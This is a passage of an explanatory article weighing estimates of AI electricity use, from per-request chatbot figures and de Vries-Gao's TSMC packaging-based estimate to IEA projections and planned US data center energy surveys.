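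Their best-known finding is that prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high. It is doubtful that these estimates include De Vries's figure of 2.9 Wh. The researchers list it in their comparison table as outside their range, and it is about nine times their median. But in the text they apply the factor of 4 to 20 to three other numbers: a measurement by the AI Energy Score project and two IEA estimates from 2025. These are about 11, 21 and 4 times the study's medians for the same models, which is evidently where the range comes from.

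They call de Vries's number outdated and say it reflects "no batching, no serving engine" (a serving engine is software for running models efficiently). That description fits the BLOOM measurement better than the 2.9 Wh figure. Patel and Ahmad had assumed that OpenAI used its chips twice as effectively as NVIDIA's serving software, FasterTransformer, would allow. The main fault in their estimate was the answer length they assumed.

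All eight researchers declare that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI services and runs the data centers behind them. They used open models and public data, so outsiders can check the work. Independent tests broadly support it, though most such tests measure only the energy used by the chips. For one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, two other groups measured 0.21 Wh, below the study's 0.39 Wh. For the smaller Mixtral 8x22B, the measured figure was 0.11 Wh, above the study's 0.06 Wh.

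The choice of conditions matters more. The study covers text answers from servers that are busy nearly all the time, with demand never falling below half of its daily peak. By the study's own power figures, a server at a quarter of its capacity uses 72% more energy per request than a full one. The researchers also assume that token speed stays constant in very long answers, although it declines, and they acknowledge that this probably makes their figure for reasoning too low.

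The median can also mislead, because multiplying 0.31 Wh, or Google's median of 0.24 Wh, by a number of requests gives a total that is much too low. The researchers calculate that a billion ordinary requests a day would use 0.73 GWh, or 0.73 Wh each, more than twice their median. Most answers are short, but a few are very long and raise the mean without moving the median. Together with differences between the models, this brings the mean to about 0.56 Wh. The researchers then add 31% for uneven demand, network equipment and spare servers, which the figure per request leaves out.

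If one request in ten needs a long reasoning answer, the total rises to 1.7 GWh, an average of 1.7 Wh per request, which is more than half of de Vries's figure. The researchers expect better models, software and chips to bring this total down to 0.8 GWh. They also write that 10 billion requests a day would use only about 1.2 TWh a year, but that number already includes expected savings. At their present-day rate, those requests would use 2.7 TWh a year, or 6.2 TWh if one in ten needed a long answer.

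### Was it wrong in 2023?

The calculations behind 2.9 Wh and 0.3 Wh differ in almost every assumption.

| | De Vries, from SemiAnalysis | Epoch AI | Oviedo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 2.9 Wh | 0.3 Wh | 0.31 Wh (median) |
| Length of answer | 2,000 tokens | 500 tokens | 300 tokens (median) |
| Parameters | 175 billion | 100 billion in use per token | three models with over 200 billion in total |
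| Chip | A100 | H100 | H100 |
| Share of maximum power | 100% | 70% | about 70% |
| Cooling and other overhead | Left out | Included | Included |

Newer chips and leaner models have made the old figure partly out of date, but Epoch AI considers the assumed length of the answer the most important reason for the gap. It cites a large collection of chatbot conversations in which responses averaged under 270 tokens. Energy use rises roughly in line with the number of tokens produced, so cutting the answer from 2,000 tokens to 500 reduces the estimate from 2.9 Wh to about 0.7 Wh without any change in technology. With the 350 tokens that Patel and Ahmad counted in Bing's answers, the estimate falls to 0.5 Wh.

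The figure of 3 Wh was probably several times too high, even for early 2023. This is uncertain because OpenAI has never published its server count or traffic for that period. The service had also grown so suddenly that it may have run inefficiently, and Bing's answers may have been shorter than ChatGPT's. But Patel and Ahmad had published better evidence on answer length months before de Vries used their first estimate, and a range of 0.5 to 3 Wh would have been easier to defend.

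The claim that a chatbot request uses ten times as much energy as a Google search has not held up either. If a short chatbot answer now uses 0.3 Wh, it matches Google's 2009 figure for a search. Oviedo and colleagues think that figure is probably too high for a modern search, but they found no newer one, so the match doesn't show that the two use equal energy today.

### Agents and total demand

Even a correct figure for a short answer would be a poor guide to how people use AI now. After a single instruction, an agent, which is a system that carries out a task in many steps, may call a model dozens of times, search files, run code and check its own work. Mytton argues that this makes energy per request a weak unit, and prefers energy per completed task. According to the IEA, agents, reasoning models and video generators can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than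 simple text generation. If one request in a hundred used 500 times as much energy as each of the others, it would account for more than 80% of the electricity.

The same agency now calculates that running all conventional internet searches as simple AI text requests would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use. Its earlier figure was almost 10 TWh, also a small part of the total.

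People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion requests a day in July 2025. A year of short answers at that rate would use 0.7 TWh at the Microsoft study's mean of 0.73 Wh per request, or 2.6 TWh at de Vries's old, inflated figure of 2.9 Wh. Even the higher total is less than 3% of the 95 TWh that Gartner estimated for all AI servers in 2025. The rest includes training, other companies' services, long reasoning, images and video, and idle servers, in proportions that outsiders don't know.

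For this reason, the lower figure is not evidence that AI's total consumption is small. Microsoft promoted the study as an answer to whether AI can "scale sustainably", but an estimate of energy per text request is not enough to answer that question. Oviedo and colleagues are more careful, and warn that people may make more and longer requests as efficiency improves. In 2025, the energy needed for each task fell steeply, but the IEA found that electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew by 50%.

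## The 2025 estimate from chip-packaging capacity

The 2023 forecast relied on a stock analyst's projection of NVIDIA's sales. In May 2025, de Vries-Gao (2025) made a new estimate in *Artificial intelligence* by counting chips at TSMC's packaging lines, which nearly all leading AI accelerators pass through. He calculated that AI hardware made in 2023 and 2024 could draw 5.3 to 9.4 GW, or 46 to 82 TWh over a year. He also projected that the draw could reach 23 GW by the end of 2025, which is the source of the claim that AI would soon use almost half of all data center power.

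### Why he changed method

This work would be unnecessary if technology companies published how much of their energy goes to AI. Google's researchers once did, reporting that machine learning took 10% to 15% of the company's energy from 2019 to 2021. No other large technology company disclosed as much, and Google has since stopped publishing the figure. In its 2024 environmental report, Google called the distinction between AI and other computing "not meaningful".

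Hardware suppliers don't usually publish their output either, because they owe their clients confidentiality. De Vries-Gao therefore used analysts' estimates, which he called a last resort, and compared them with what TSMC's executives had told investors.

He based the estimate on TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity because analysts broadly agreed on the figure. Accelerators from NVIDIA, AMD and Google all needed this packaging. TSMC's executives said in both 2023 and 2024 that they could not meet demand, so capacity was a good guide to output.

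### From wafers to accelerators

In the main version of CoWoS, TSMC mounts the processor and memory on an interposer, a piece of silicon that connects them. It cuts the interposers from round wafers up to 300 millimeters across. De Vries-Gao compares the calculation to working out how many business cards a printer can cut from a stack of paper, given the size of the card and the number of sheets.

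Analysts put TSMC's chip-packaging capacity at 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. They estimated that NVIDIA used 44% of this capacity in 2023 and 48% in 2024, while AMD used 8% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. De Vries-Gao split NVIDIA's 2023 wafers equally between its Ampere chips (such as the A100) and its Hopper chips (such as the H100). For 2024, he assigned 43,000 of NVIDIA's wafers to its new Blackwell chips and the rest to Hopper.

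| Accelerator | Wafers | Units per wafer | Units | Rated power per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Ampere, 2023 | 27,642 | 28 | 774,000 | 400 W | 0.31 GW |
| NVIDIA Hopper, 2023 | 27,642 | 29 | 802,000 | 700 W | 0.56 GW |
| AMD MI200, 2023 | 10,442 | 16 | 167,000 | 500 W | 0.08 GW |
| NVIDIA Hopper, 2024 | 115,059 | 29 | 3,337,000 | 700 W | 2.34 GW |
| AMD MI300, 2024 | 32,774 | 12 | 393,000 | 750 W | 0.29 GW |
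| NVIDIA Blackwell, 2024 | 43,000 | 7 | 301,000 | 700 W | 0.21 GW |

The total is 3.8 GW, and Hopper chips account for about three-quarters of it.

In the earlier commentary, de Vries expected NVIDIA to deliver 100,000 servers in 2023, which would hold 800,000 accelerators. The wafer count implies almost 1.6 million. Some of those chips may have reached customers in 2024, but the earlier figure was probably too low.

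### From accelerators to electricity

NVIDIA and AMD used only 57% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity over the two years. Much of the rest went to companies such as Broadcom, which makes Google's in-house accelerators. Google doesn't publish the specifications de Vries-Gao needed, so he assumed that these chips use as much power per wafer as NVIDIA's and AMD's. This assumption raises his estimate from 3.8 GW to 6.7 GW.

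De Vries-Gao then added the power used by the rest of each server. An NVIDIA server with eight H100 chips has a rated power of 10.2 kW, of which the chips account for 5.6 kW. He added 79% to the chips' power, the lowest figure he found for typical AI servers. This brought the total to 6.8 GW for NVIDIA and AMD, and 12.0 GW for all makers.

Finally, he assumed a utilization rate of 65% and a PUE of 1.2. Multiplying by both gives 5.3 GW for NVIDIA and AMD and 9.4 GW for all companies. Over a full year that is 46 to 82 TWh, about as much electricity as a country such as Switzerland, Austria or Finland uses.

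The low end of the range leaves out every other maker, so it can't be an estimate of AI's total, and the range, as in 2023, isn't a margin of error. The high end, 82 TWh, is the figure to compare with other totals, though it too leaves out chips made before 2023.

De Vries-Gao divided both ends of the range by the 415 TWh that all data centers used in 2024, according to the IEA, and got 11% to 20%. This compares electricity use in 2025 with a total for 2024, which leaves out the hardware that companies installed during 2025. The result is therefore not AI's share in either year, though it gives an idea of the scale.

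### Which inputs matter most

The rated power of most of the chips is public. The wafer totals, each customer's share and the division between chip generations are analysts' estimates. TSMC confirmed only that its capacity had more than doubled in 2024 and that AI took up nearly all of it. The analysts may have relied on the same sources as one another.

De Vries-Gao found that the result depends mostly on utilization and PUE. With utilization between 55% and 75% and a PUE between 1.1 and 1.3, the estimate for all makers ranges from 64 to 103 TWh. His PUE of 1.2 is well below the global average of 1.56 that he cites, which would raise the estimate from 82 to 107 TWh. But 1.2 matches the limit Germany set for new data centers from July 2026, and most AI data centers are new.

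The 65% utilization rate has a weaker basis. It comes from a trade article about how quickly data center chips wear out, and a chip that is busy 65% of the time doesn't necessarily draw 65% of its rated power. According to the article's headline, these chips last only one to three years. The 2023 chips make up a quarter of the rated power in his count for NVIDIA and AMD, and some of them would have failed by 2025 if the headline were right.

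The assumption about other makers' chips deserves more attention than it gets in the commentary. By de Vries-Gao's figures, a wafer of Hopper chips has a rated power of about 20 kW, while a wafer of AMD's MI300 chips has only 9 kW. The total is 68 TWh if the other makers' chips resemble AMD's and 95 TWh if they resemble Hopper. This uncertainty is almost as large as the one from utilization and PUE.

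Morgan Stanley analysts thought each wafer would yield 14 Blackwell chips, but de Vries-Gao used seven because NVIDIA and TSMC were having trouble making them. Using 14 would raise the 2024 figure of 3.8 GW by only about 6%. The choice matters much more for 2025, when NVIDIA was moving most of its production to Blackwell.

### The claim that AI would use almost half

TSMC planned to double its CoWoS capacity again in 2025. De Vries-Gao assumed that the power demand of new hardware would double too. By his method, hardware from 2023 draws 2.6 GW and hardware from 2024 draws 6.8 GW. Doubling the 2024 figure gives 13.6 GW for 2025, and the three years total 23 GW. He wrote that this was "approaching half" of what data centers had used in 2024.

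The "half" comes from assuming a steady 23 GW, which would use 201 TWh in a year, or 49% of the 415 TWh that data centers used in 2024. But AI would draw 23 GW only at the end of 2025, and by then data centers would be using more than in 2024, partly because of the same AI hardware. On de Vries-Gao's assumptions, AI's draw rises from 9.4 to 23 GW during 2025. If it rises steadily, the average is 16.2 GW, or 142 TWh over the year. That would be 29% of the 485 TWh that the IEA says data centers used in 2025.

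Even the 29% figure is right only if companies switch on every accelerator as soon as TSMC packages it. Someone first has to build the chip into a server, ship it and find a data center with enough power. If that takes six months, the average for 2025 falls to about 10 GW, or 89 TWh, which is 18% of the total.

The doubling is also doubtful. If every wafer in 2025 had gone to 1,000-watt Blackwell chips, with seven chips per wafer, twice as many wafers would have added slightly less power than NVIDIA's and AMD's wafers did in 2024. With Morgan Stanley's estimate of 14 chips per wafer, the added power would nearly have doubled. The projection of 23 GW therefore requires a yield much closer to Morgan Stanley's figure than to the one de Vries-Gao had just used. He did warn that poor yields could slow production, and he also mentioned export controls, weaker demand for AI, and the difficulty of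 finding enough electricity, which Google had called a "power capacity crisis".

Press coverage focused on the projection rather than the estimate. GMX's *AI might account for nearly half of global datacentre power* (2025) reported that de Vries-Gao believed AI could represent "up to 49 per cent" of data center energy by the end of the year. The wording is properly tentative, but the 49% was relative to the 2024 total, not the total at the end of 2025. Based on the IEA's figures for total use, 23 GW would have been about 40% of data center power use by then. GMX also described 23 GW as twice the power use of the Netherlands, which is roughly right.

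### Comparison with the International Energy Agency

A month before the commentary appeared, the IEA estimated that AI servers used 24% of all server electricity in 2024 and 15% of all data center electricity, according to Scientific American's *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030*. De Vries thought this was an underestimate and called the IEA's report "a bit vague when it comes to AI specifically".

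De Vries-Gao's own method doesn't support that objection. The IEA's 15% is 62 TWh and covers only the servers' own electricity use. Adding cooling at a PUE of 1.2 makes it about 75 TWh, or 18% of the total. De Vries-Gao's estimate of 82 TWh, or 20%, is only slightly higher, and it assumes that everything TSMC packaged by the end of 2024 ran for a full year. If AI's power draw rose steadily from 2.6 to 9.4 GW during 2024, his method gives 52 TWh for that year, or 13%. Including the older chips he left out would bring his figure closer to the IEA's, but the IEA's figure was not obviously too low.

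In April 2026 the agency published another report on the subject, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Total data center electricity use had risen 17% in 2025. The agency's summary doesn't give a 2025 figure in terawatt-hours for AI-focused data centers, but its projections imply one. Spencer and colleagues expect these sites to use about 465 TWh in 2030, out of 950 TWh for all data centers, which leaves 485 TWh for conventional sites. According to Kauf (2026), in slides also titled *Key questions on energy and AI*, conventional sites will use 40% more in 2030 than in 2025, so they used about 346 TWh in 2025. AI-focused sites used the rest of the 2025 total, about 140 TWh, or 29%.

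| Estimate | What it covers | Electricity | Share of data center use |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries-Gao, as published | Hardware made in 2023 and 2024, running for all of 2025 | 46–82 TWh | 11–20% of 2024 total |
| De Vries-Gao's projection, as published | The draw at the end of 2025, continued for a year | 201 TWh | 49% of 2024 total |
| The same projection, averaged over 2025 | All hardware made from 2023 to 2025 | 142 TWh | 29% of 2025 total |
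| The same, with a six-month delay | Hardware in use during 2025 | 89 TWh | 18% of 2025 total |
| IEA, implied by its 2026 projections | AI-focused data centers in 2025 | about 140 TWh | 29% of 2025 total |

The IEA's figure of 15% for AI's share in 2024 leaves out cooling, storage and networks, so comparing it with the 29% for 2025 doesn't show that the share doubled in a year. Use at AI-focused sites grew by half in 2025, so it was already about 93 TWh in 2024, or 22% of the total. If AI's share of cooling, storage and networks matched its 24% share of server electricity, AI would have used about 100 TWh in 2024, so the agency's two reports are roughly consistent.

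The match between 142 and 140 TWh is partly luck. The IEA counts everything in an AI-focused data center, including older accelerators and ordinary servers, which de Vries-Gao leaves out. The IEA also appears to assume far fewer new chips. Spencer and colleagues expect companies to add about 20 GW of accelerated servers a year by 2030, when they expect accelerator shipments to be 2.2 times those of 2025. Unless newer servers draw less power per chip, that implies at most 9 GW of new servers in 2025, while de Vries-Gao's doubling implies 17 GW of rated power. Gartner's estimate of 95 TWh for AI servers in 2025, or about 114 TWh with cooling at a PUE of 1.2, also suggests that 142 TWh is high.

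None of these figures is based on metered electricity use. The IEA builds its model from industry data on server shipments, so the model depends on some of the same supply chain that de Vries-Gao examined.

His method may also be harder to repeat because it works only while packaging limits production. The IEA reports that high-bandwidth memory, which accelerators also need, has since become scarce and will probably remain so through at least the end of 2027. If the shortage leaves some of TSMC's packaging capacity unused, a count of wafers based on that capacity will overstate the number of chips.

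### What companies have to disclose

De Vries-Gao argued that only regulation would produce better numbers, and he criticized the European Union's AI Act. The act makes most environmental disclosure voluntary, but it requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to disclose the energy they use for training. De Vries-Gao thought that inference, which already used more energy than training at Google, had probably grown in importance, so even complete training figures would leave out much of what he was trying to estimate. The rules for these models were not due to take effect until August 2025, too late to cover the growth of 2023 and 2024. When members of the European Parliament raised concerns about voluntary disclosure, the European Commission replied only that it would evaluate the act within two years of its application.

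He also wanted to know where companies install the hardware, because the carbon emissions and water use per unit of electricity depend on the local grid. He later wrote about this in his research article *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*.

The United States has started by surveying data centers. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), which produces the government's energy statistics, began three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centers in those areas and planned to ask each about at least one site. The following month, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office announced that the agency planned a mandatory survey (*Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*, 2026).

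The formal proposal followed on 27 November 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency wants annual reports from every American data center with at least 1 MW of computing capacity and expects about 1,400 responses. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. Despite the senators' announcement, the agency did not state in the notice whether companies would have to respond.

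The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring the agency to include data centers in Form 861, an existing energy survey. This may provide a second source of data.

A national count would greatly improve the figure for total data center use, which de Vries-Gao had to take from the IEA's model. It would show AI's share only if the agency also asked about accelerators or the work they do. The pilots covered "server metrics", but the agency has not listed the questions for the national survey. It plans to run the survey in 2027, collect data for 2026, and publish only combined results, so outsiders still won't know how much electricity any one company uses.
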